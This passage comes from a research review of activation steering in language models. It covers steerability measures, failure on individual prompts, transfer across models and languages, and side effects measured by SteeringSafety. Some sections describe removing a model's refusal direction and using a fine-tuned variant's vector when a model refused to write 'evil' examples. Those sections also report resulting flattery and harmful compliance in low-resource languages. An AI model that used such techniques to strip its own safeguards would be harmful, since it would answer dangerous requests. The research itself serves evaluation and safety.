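3. Steer the model on new claims and on essays with known flaws, at several strengths and in both directions. Include a random vector and a prompt that asks for politeness without any change in substance.
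4. Have people rate politeness and warmth separately, without knowing which replies the researchers steered. Record the verdict, the number of flaws mentioned, the length and the stated degree of certainty.
5. Compare the vectors and the prompt at settings that people rate as equally polite.

If steering changes only the model's tone, the model should correct as many false claims and point out as many flaws as before. If steering makes it more agreeable, it will agree with more claims, both true and false. If steering has damaged its knowledge, it will misjudge more claims of both kinds.

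Hedging is part of negative politeness, but the same words can also express doubt. "Might I suggest that the wall is too narrow?" is indirect but fairly clear, whereas "The wall might be too narrow" expresses doubt about whether it is too narrow. Counting the word "might" would not distinguish the two.

The test also has to be fairly large. If the unsteered model endorses 20% of 200 false claims, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a small increase could easily be due to chance. Using the same claims with and without steering makes the comparison more precise.

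Even with a perfectly balanced contrast set, the polite vector might make the model more agreeable, because later layers may connect politeness with agreeableness. In that case, better examples wouldn't solve the problem, and the steering itself would have to change.

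## Whether the direction works on new prompts

A vector that makes a model politer on average may still make some of its answers ruder. Most results so far are averages over prompts that resemble the contrast set, so they don't show how often steering fails on individual prompts or whether it works on different kinds of prompts. In multiple-choice tests that checked for these failures, steering shifted answers the wrong way on roughly a third of inputs.

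### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied both problems, starting with a measure of how well a vector works. Each of their test questions has two answers, one that matches the target behaviour and one that doesn't. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The model's propensity for the behaviour is the difference between two of these scores:

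*m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)*

Tan and colleagues add the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, average *m* over the test questions at each strength, and fit a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. An invented test with two questions and three strengths shows what it can hide:

| | *m* at strength −1 | *m* at strength 0 | *m* at strength 1 | Slope |
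|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

For a single question, a steerability of 1.5 would mean that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 4.5. Here 1.5 is an average, and steering pushes the second question away from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues call such an input anti-steerable. The slope of the average equals the average of the questions' slopes, so it doesn't show how many questions have negative slopes.

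Logits have a clear advantage over counting answers because they have no ceiling. Hao and colleagues, who counted answers, point out that a model that is honest 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points. But *m* can change a lot without changing the model's answer. If *m* is −6 and steering adds 2, the other answer is still about 55 times as likely.

### Inputs steered the wrong way

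Tan and colleagues tested CAA vectors on 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 behaviours, such as seeking power or holding a particular political view. They computed a vector from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the layer and tested on the remaining 50%.

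Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, and in several almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes clustered around one value for behaviours that steered well, such as accepting a neutral change of goals. They often formed two separate clusters for behaviours that steered badly, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and in some datasets one of these clusters was negative.

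An input counts as anti-steerable if its score moves the wrong way by any amount, so even a useless vector that changed scores at random would make about half of the inputs anti-steerable. A share of almost half is therefore less alarming than it may seem. Two separate clusters are more worrying, because the vector then has a real effect on many inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. Raising the steering strength would push those inputs further the wrong way.

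The answer format explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had made A and B the matching answer equally often, and likewise "Yes" and "No", so the vectors should not have encoded a letter or a word. Despite this balancing, the models were easier to steer when the matching answer had a particular label, and the favoured label differed between datasets. It was B for the neutral change of goals and A for questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. In many datasets, however, the labels explained only a small part of the variation.

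A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets, almost all of them had the same best layer as before. Datasets that steered badly in one model also tended to steer badly in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggests that the problem lies more in the behaviour and its examples than in the model. The models may not represent some behaviours as a single direction, or one label may cover several behaviours that they represent separately. The second possibility would matter for toxicity, which includes both threats and swearing, and for politeness, which can be friendly or deferential.

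### When the instructions change

To test the vectors on new prompts, Tan and colleagues kept the questions and changed the instructions around them. One behaviour they tested was the belief that no humans are watching. The default system prompt described a helpful, honest and concise assistant. For the variations, they used either the system prompt or the start of the user's message to tell the model that humans were or weren't watching it.

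They then computed a vector under one set of instructions and applied it under another. In the milder tests, they computed the vector with the default prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the harsher tests, they computed the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it with a message that discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

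The vectors mostly kept working. Across datasets, steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, though, and would stay at 1 if every slope fell by half. The slopes were in fact lower on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Tan and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of the possible effect survives:

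*relative steerability = slope of the old vector in the new setting / slope of a vector computed in the new setting*

If the old vector has a slope of 0.9 under the new instructions and a freshly computed one has a slope of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.75.

Directions tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and relative steerability was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). It still points to a practical problem, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't show by itself. For example, a politeness direction computed under a friendly system prompt may have less effect under a prompt that asks for blunt answers, where people would most want it to work.

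### Why some behaviours steer better than others

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations of the contrast set, and Braun extended the analysis in a longer study released in February 2026. Both studies used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets that match Tan and colleagues' selection. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions.

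If the contrast examples were simply badly written, a better format might solve the problem. Braun's seven prompt formats, which worked about equally well on average, differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour came first, and whether five solved examples came first. All of them moved many inputs the wrong way at a strength of 1:

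| Datasets | Share of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on format |
|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | About half |

How easily each behaviour could be steered correlated strongly across most formats. The correlation was much weaker for individual inputs, and for some pairs of formats it was negative. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore move the right way with another vector for the same behaviour.

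What did predict success was how well the pairs in a contrast set agreed with each other. Braun measures this by comparing each pair's activation difference with the steering vector *v*:

*directional agreement = average of cos(difference for pair i, v)*

Suppose one contrast set has the differences (3, 0) and (3, 0), and another has (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both average to (3, 0), so they give the same steering vector. Agreement, the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, is 1 for the first set but 0.6 for the second, because neither difference in the second set points in the same direction as the vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

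Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Each difference in the second set has a length of 5, but their average has a length of 3. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set were equally long, agreement would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. Even the most steerable datasets were far from having one shared direction.

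High agreement does not guarantee good steering, however. The formats that gave an instruction without filling in the answer had such high agreement that ten pairs produced almost the same vector as the whole set, yet they steered no better than the other formats. This is probably because the same instruction preceded every question, so its wording affected every difference in the same way. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but misleading across formats.

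### A signal-to-noise ratio for contrast sets

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such predictors on more models. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of the difference of means divided by the variance within the two groups:

*SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of first group + total variance of second group)*

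A group's total variance is the sum of the variances of its activation numbers. In the earlier example, the toxic group is (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the non-toxic group is (0, 1) and (2, 3). Each number has a variance of 1 within each group, so each group's total variance is 2. The difference of means is (3, 0), whose squared length is 9, so the SNR is 9/(2 + 2), or 2.25.

This calculation divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of examples. Some software divides by one less, which would give 1.125 here. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of examples.

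The discriminability index *d′* also predicted steerability in Braun's study. It includes only variation along the steering vector, whereas SNR includes variation in every direction. Suppose the activations had a third number with the same average in both groups and a variance of 8 in each. *d′* would stay at 3, but the SNR would fall to 9/20, or 0.45.

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed SNR and steerability at different layers for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. SNR and steerability were correlated at *r* = 0.76 overall, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. In individual models, *r* ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

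Each data point is one dataset at one layer, so the correlation might exist only because some layers are better than others for everything. It stayed at 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the differences between layers. Removing the differences between datasets also left it at 0.74, but the rank correlation fell to 0.56. SNR therefore seems to predict which behaviours will steer well somewhat better than it ranks the layers for one behaviour.

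The length of the vector could also inflate the correlation. A longer vector changes the activations more at the same steering strength, and its squared length is the numerator of the SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets by separately correlating the numerator and the denominator with steerability. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part alone in every model except the smaller Qwen.

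To find out what SNR detects, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour and mixed it with many unrelated features. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other features active at once. A low SNR therefore suggests that the difference of means is not close to the right direction. A high SNR is weaker evidence that the direction is right, because a confound could also produce one, as with *d′*. The experiment did not test for this, since the unrelated features had the same distribution in both groups.

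These are all correlations. A clean linear representation inside the model might produce both the high SNR and the good steering, so editing the examples to raise the SNR might achieve nothing. The instruction formats in Braun's study are one reason for this concern. The evidence also comes almost entirely from CAA vectors and multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not check whether vectors with a high SNR leave free text fluent. Few of the datasets are close to toxicity, refusal or politeness. One of the safety sets is about offensive content, but it tests whether a model recognises such content, not whether it avoids writing it.

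### Predicting failure on a single prompt

A ratio computed over a whole contrast set can't identify which inputs steering will move the wrong way. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict success on each input from how far its activation lay along the steering direction. This worked for multiple-choice datasets with a high *d′* but failed for those with a low *d′*. In free text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and ways of computing the vector.

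*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes SteerBoost, which predicts from the first few tokens of a steered answer whether the steering will succeed. SteerBoost runs the unsteered model over the same tokens and compares the two sets of activations. On new combinations of prompts and concepts already seen in training, it reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 with difference-of-means vectors, where 1 would mean no errors. An application could use such a predictor to stop a failing answer early, but its developers would first have to train the predictor on examples of successful and failed steering.

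*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores a concept by how well it lines up with the step that turns activations into words. Continents scored up to 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, which scored below 0.05, steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Hundia and colleagues note that such a check needs one correct next token. Politeness has no such token, so the check would be hard to apply to it.

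### Realistic prompts

Hao and colleagues changed the prompts much more than Tan and colleagues did. They used Model-Written Evaluations to compute vectors for nine traits, including agreeableness, honesty and power-seeking. They then tested the vectors on 540 questions meant to resemble what users ask, such as whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. Half the questions offered two options and half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the trait and for coherence.

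The same vectors had increased the target behaviour at moderate strengths on held-out multiple-choice questions, but they made no obvious difference on the new questions in either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Hao and colleagues saw a slight upward trend at strengths between −2 and 2, which they describe as perhaps a faint signal.

Hao and colleagues' result is far more negative than Tan and colleagues', but the two are compatible because Tan and colleagues changed only a sentence or two around the same multiple-choice questions. Hao and colleagues changed the questions, their subjects and the form of the answer together, so we can't tell from their experiment which change was responsible.

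The answer format may well be the cause. The vectors were computed from answer letters, and steering can affect letters and written text quite differently. Hundia and colleagues steered free text well using vectors computed from full responses, or from instructions just before the response, but their test prompts were of the same kind as the ones used to compute the vectors. To settle the question, someone would need to compute both kinds of vector for the same traits and try them on the same realistic prompts, which nobody has done yet.

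DeepSeek R1 wrote the "realistic" prompts, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts don't come from real users and that nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ratings. The main results are averages over all nine traits, which could hide one or two traits that transferred well. In a separate experiment, an automated search found inputs that reversed a steered answer, but these were garbled phrases that a user is unlikely to type by accident.

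### A test to run before relying on a vector

The activations from the contrast set can expose a poor vector cheaply, but only written answers to new prompts can show that a vector is good enough to use. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Compute the directional agreement and the SNR from at least 150 pairs. With that many, the vectors for most of Braun's datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500 pairs. No general pass mark exists, so compare the values with those of a vector that already works in the same model and format, and with those from shuffled labels.
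2. Collect about 200 test prompts from the same source as the contrast set and another 200 from the intended use, such as real customer messages.
3. Have the model answer every prompt at several strengths, both positive and negative, and score the text for the behaviour. Generate several answers each time, since two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance.
4. Fit a slope for each prompt. Report the average slope, the spread and the share of negative slopes, and count separately the prompts on which the behaviour got worse by an amount that a user would notice. Do the same for a random vector of equal length.
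5. Repeat the test under every system prompt that the application uses, and with users who ask for the opposite behaviour. Calculate the relative steerability in each case.
6. Read the answers that moved furthest in the wrong direction and look for anything their prompts have in common.

If the vector works on the first set of prompts but not the second, it probably depends on something specific to the contrast set, and examples from the intended use may help. If it fails on both, the behaviour may have no single usable direction in that model, and a prompt or a trained method is a better choice. If the average is good but many prompts have clearly negative slopes, increasing the strength will probably make the results on those prompts worse.

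The acceptable failure rate depends on the behaviour. One curt reply in ten might be tolerable from a model steered toward politeness. For a vector meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, the most important failures are requests that the model refuses without steering but answers with it. If a test of 200 requests finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no such failures.

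## Whether the recipe works on other models, languages and uses

Repeating a steering recipe from the start on another model often works, although the results vary a great deal between models. For example, if a recipe produces a vector that makes Llama more polite, the same recipe may produce a politeness vector for Qwen. Copying the Llama vector itself into Qwen fails unless something connects the two models' activations, such as a learned map or a shared parent model.

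### Repeating the recipe

The simplest test keeps the examples and the procedure fixed and changes only the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this with CAA for seven behaviours, including refusal, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering each model toward and away from each behaviour gives 56 combinations. Raj chose strengths that should lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three tests of general ability. At those strengths, 48 of the 56 clearly moved the answers to held-out multiple-choice questions in the intended direction.

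The recipe transferred to other models better than its settings did. The best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen. Someone who reused Llama's layer in Qwen would steer at too early a layer, and might wrongly conclude that Qwen can't be steered.

Written answers were also less consistent than multiple-choice ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the four models, steering toward sycophancy raised a judge's score from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering away lowered it to 1.35. With steering toward refusal, the refusal score was 2.51, compared with 2.62 without steering. With only 24 prompts per behaviour, that isn't good evidence of a decrease, but there is no sign of the increase expected from the multiple-choice results. Gao and colleagues had found much the same for refusal in Llama 2.

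*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that a steering strength that worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-70M could do almost nothing in Gemma-3-1B, whose sparse-autoencoder features had values about 160 times as large. Setting the strength separately for each model recovered 93 to 99% of the best effect found by a full search, in all four model families. Steering therefore sometimes appears to fail in a new model only because the strength has not been rescaled.

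### Thirty-six models

Rescaling doesn't explain every failure. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from 14 families. The original papers each covered only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. On the first Llama model, which its inventors had used, DoLa raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. Accuracy improved on one of the nine other models, stayed the same on five and fell on three.

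The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. If a prompt contains several words with their opposites, for instance, the vector should make the model give opposites without seeing any examples. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the model adds the result to its activations. A task vector is a single activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's own activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and compared the accuracy with that of a prompt containing five examples. The table gives the share of combinations of model and task that reached each level:

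| Method | At least half the prompt's accuracy | At least 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination. Even so, tuned function vectors reached less than half the prompt's accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

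Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers and attention heads, the vocabulary size and several other features of the models, but found no pattern. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It helped function vectors on average but made task vectors worse.

The study did not test CAA, and finding a country's capital is very different from being polite. But function vectors use the same steering equation, so the results are a good reason not to assume a method will work in a model where nobody has tried it.

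### Size and family

The evidence on model size conflicts. In the Pythia family, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* classed five of 23 concepts as steerable at 160 million parameters and nine at 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering more than tripled. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), OLMo-7B scored higher than OLMo-32B on a combined measure of success, coherence and diversity in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and method. The difference was statistically significant in ten combinations, with the smaller model ahead in eight and the larger in two.

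Both results could be right, since the size ranges hardly overlap and the Pythia study measured the probability of a single word, while the OLMo study judged whole texts. A larger model might represent more concepts clearly and still write worse text when steered. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, however, larger models kept their quality better, so the effect of size on whole texts isn't consistent either. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also found that the effectiveness of CAA varied with model size, and recommended adapting the method to each model.

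Models of similar size can also respond differently to steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied one procedure to 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In Qwen, 16 of the traits were weak without steering and grew stronger with it. Only seven behaved this way in gpt-oss, which already showed another seven strongly, and steering had little effect on most of the rest. Impoliteness was steerable in both models. The results probably differ because the two developers trained their models toward different default behaviour.

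### What alignment training changes

If refusal comes from alignment training, which makes a model helpful and safe, then a refusal direction should resemble the change this training made to the model's activations. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B before and after alignment training. For each of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, Nakamura subtracted the original model's activation from the aligned model's.

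The obvious way to do this is misleading. People normally give the aligned model its chat template and the original model plain text, so the difference includes the effect of the template. Nakamura therefore gave both models the same template. That still wasn't enough to isolate refusal, because alignment training changes the activations for harmless requests too. The last step subtracts this general change:

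*corrected change = (aligned − original, for a harmful request) − average of (aligned − original) over harmless requests*

Nakamura then found the main direction of the corrected changes and compared it with the aligned model's difference-of-means refusal direction. The cosine similarity, averaged over the layers, was 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Without the last subtraction, the similarity was between 0.18 and 0.39.

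The method itself produces part of this match. The average corrected change equals the aligned model's refusal direction minus the same harmful-minus-harmless difference in the original model. If that difference were zero, the average change would be exactly the refusal direction. The values for Llama and Gemma are therefore high partly because the difference in the original models was small or pointed in a similar direction.

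The three model families can still be usefully compared, because all three had the same treatment. In Qwen, the similarity reached 0.80 at the best layer, so the choice of layer matters more in that model. Refusal also depended mainly on one direction of change in Gemma, but on several in Llama and Qwen. The recipe gives a refusal direction in all three models, but in Qwen that direction accounts for less of what alignment training did.

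### Why a vector can't simply move to another model

An activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a Llama vector can't be added to a Gemma activation. A Gemma vector could be added to a Qwen-2.5-7B activation, which also has 3,584 numbers, but it would be meaningless there because each model's own training determines what its numbers represent. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation implies that the tenth number in Gemma need not correspond to the tenth number in Qwen.

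A map between the models can solve both problems. Researchers run the same texts through models A and B, and fit a grid of weights *M* and an offset *c* so that

*activation in B ≈ M · (activation in A) + c*

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector for model B is *M·v*. For example, suppose whenever the first number in model A rises by 1, the third number in model B tends to rise by 4. The vector (2, 0) in model A then becomes (0, 0, 8) in model B.

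Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 12,800 neutral texts, most of them unrelated to truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts they wanted to steer. They compared each transferred difference-of-means vector with one computed directly in the receiving model, at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The transferred vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the directly computed ones.

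Probes transferred better, keeping 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. A direction that still detects a behaviour after transfer may therefore have lost much of its ability to change it. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral ones. Including texts closer to the intended use when fitting the maps would probably help.

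Most other work has moved vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) transferred a related kind of steering from GPT2-large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved CAA vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion one, and in most cases they had effects similar to those of the original vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also used vectors from small models to steer larger ones. How well the transfer works depends on the behaviour. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred vectors could make a model answer in some languages but not in others, and they worked less well for instructions about format.

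The test closest to refusal concerns tool calls, which are a model's requests for a program to do something. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) computed directions associated with harmful calls, such as those that exclude job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They transferred these directions to larger models using maps fitted only on harmless requests. Steering away from harmful calls reduced their rate by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B.

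The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is encouraging but uncertain. The reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which model judged the calls. When Bonás and colleagues steered the same model in the opposite direction, a control vector with shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one, so the effect may not be specific to the transferred direction.

Transferring a vector also takes nearly as much access as computing a new one. Researchers must read the receiving model's activations to fit the map between the two models, then test steering strengths on that model. Transfer makes most sense when the receiving model shows the behaviour too rarely to provide enough examples for computing a new vector.

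### Variants of one model

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent start with identical weights, so their activations usually have similar coordinates. A vector from one can therefore be used in the other without mapping it to new coordinates. For example, the vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from the base version of OLMo-3 still steered the finished chat model.

When a model won't write the contrast examples, it can help to compute the vector in a fine-tuned variant. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b refused to write text showing an "evil" trait, which left one side of the contrast set empty. A vector computed in a fine-tuned variant did steer the unmodified model, although refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. Toxicity could raise the same problem, since a safe model may refuse to write abusive examples. But the result covers one trait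 in one model, and heavier fine-tuning could change the activation space so much that the vector no longer transfers.

Bonás and colleagues took only the labels from a variant of each model, a compressed copy that stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. They recorded which requests led the copy to make harmful calls, then used those labels with the original model's activations to compute directions. The directions acted much like ones based on the original model's own behaviour, with effects that differed by at most 1.8 points. In two of the three models, the copy made harmful calls more often than the original, so fewer scenarios were enough to compute a direction.

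### Refusal in other languages

A model's activation coordinates stay the same when the language changes, so a vector computed from English requests can be added without conversion while the model reads German. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by translating the standard harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. In each of three models, adding an English, German or Thai refusal vector lowered the harmful compliance rate to nearly zero in most languages.

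The exception was Yoruba, a West African language. Gemma-2-9B answered 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba without steering and still answered 28% with the English vector. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction is universal only among languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training models, so it could have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages:

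| Language | Harmful compliance rate without steering | With the English refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English vector removed about half of the harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model remained far less safe in those languages than in English. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests could not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. This makes sense, because a Tajik contrast set can capture little refusal if the model rarely refuses in Tajik. An English vector is a better starting point for such languages.

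These rates don't show whether the added vector also makes the model refuse harmless requests, so each language needs its own test of over-refusal.

The directions for harmful tool calls transferred less evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering reduced harmful calls by 44 points when the direction and the requests were in the same language, but by only 20 points on average when the languages differed. Hindi requests were the hardest to steer. Other languages' directions reduced harmful calls in Hindi by 5 points, while Hindi's own direction reduced them by 40. A direction that combined five other languages reduced harmful calls in Arabic by 22 points, though the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios.

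This work does not cover politeness, which may well transfer less easily than refusal because the markers of politeness differ between languages, while refusing is much the same act in all of them.

### Reasoning, tools and frontier models

Most tests of refusal directions use a model that answers a written request immediately. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that when one model wrote out its reasoning first, that reasoning could reinforce or counteract the effect of a refusal direction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that access to tools changes how a model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal, so a direction may act differently when a model has tools than in conversation.

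Nearly all the models in these studies are open, because researchers need to read and change the activations. Most are ordinary transformers with 1 to 14 billion parameters, with some exceptions such as the 70-billion-parameter Llamas. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also tested its method on a compressed Llama-3.3-70B and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Accuracy on three sets of reading and commonsense questions rose by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. These gains show that steering can have some effect on such models, but not that it can control their tone or refusals.

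Results on small open models don't show that the recipe works on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The trends with size conflict even among open models, so they can't be reliably extrapolated. Frontier models also often reason at length and use tools. Most of their developers keep the weights private, so only the developers can test the recipe on those models.

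## Unintended effects on other behaviours

A vector that makes a model more polite on every prompt may also make it wordier, more flattering or more likely to answer dangerous requests. Unintended changes in other behaviours are called entanglement. They are common, sometimes large, and hard to predict from the vector alone.

### Why one vector moves several behaviours

Steering affects every behaviour whose direction is not at right angles to the steering vector. If *u* is the direction of some other behaviour, scaled to length 1, then adding *a·v* changes an activation's projection along *u* by

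*a · ‖v‖ · cos(v, u)*

A steering vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the refusal direction moves activations 2 units toward refusal at a strength of 1, regardless of its intended effect. Such overlaps may come from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Siu and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the side effects they measured, but they call it a hypothesis because their experiments could not isolate the shared components.

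The contrast set can add unintended features to the vector. For example, if the polite replies also tend to agree with the user, the vector can encode agreement as well as politeness. Better examples can remove this confound, but not an overlap between the features in the model itself.

Large additions can also push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. For example, activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, so a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line took the model's outputs far from those it produces naturally, while steering along the curve of its activations kept them close.

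*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives activations that no prompt could have produced. Because prompts are made of separate tokens and activations vary continuously, even a minute change will almost always do this, so the result is little evidence of damage. How far steering moves the activations probably matters more. Xu and colleagues assume in their model of steering that activations become less usable the further they are from their normal range. This is plausible and fits the loss of fluency at high steering strengths, but it doesn't predict which behaviours will change.

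### Entanglement in SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures side effects on 18 datasets. Siu and colleagues applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods remove or reset the projection along a difference of means, one is CAA, and two add principal components. The goal was to suppress refusal, to reduce hallucination (statements that contradict the source or have no support) or to reduce social bias. They then tested the steered model on everything else and calculated

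*entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over all the other datasets)*

If the scores on three other datasets change by −10, +2 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is √((100 + 4 + 0)/3), or 5.9 points. The average size of the changes is 4 points. Squaring gives more weight to one large change than to several small ones, which makes sense for safety, but the result doesn't show whether the changes were for better or worse.

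These are the averages over the three models, in percentage points:

| Goal of the steering | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Honesty | Hallucination | Bias | Refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | – | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | – | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.8 |

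Reasoning hardly changed, so a test of general ability alone would have missed nearly all of these side effects. Social behaviours (flattering the user, favouring particular brands, posing as a person and trying to keep the user talking) changed most when the goal was to suppress refusal, and in the worst case they worsened by 76%. That change is too large to be noise, but the smaller ones are less certain, because each behaviour had only about 110 prompts and the judge's agreement with people was moderate (0.71, where 1 is perfect).

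The top row covers removing refusal. Siu and colleagues did not test adding refusal, because that tends to make a model refuse everything. They also did not steer politeness, so the table does not show what a politeness vector would do.

Siu and colleagues split the squared changes into those that made the model worse and those that made it better. In the example above, the harmful share would be 100/104, or 96%. In the real data, leaving out political views, it was 84.3%, although only 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, while 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The share is so high because the harmful changes were typically about twice as large as the beneficial ones. Part of the reason may be that a model with a good score has more room to get worse than to improve, so even an arbitrary disturbance would look mostly harmful. Improvement outweighed harm in one cell of the table, making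 up 70% of the squared change in honesty when steering suppressed refusal.

The strangest result is that steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with left- and right-leaning opinions, by as much as 28% to the left in Gemma and 25% to the right in Llama. Because the models moved in opposite directions, the effect can't come from anything inherently political about avoiding hallucination.

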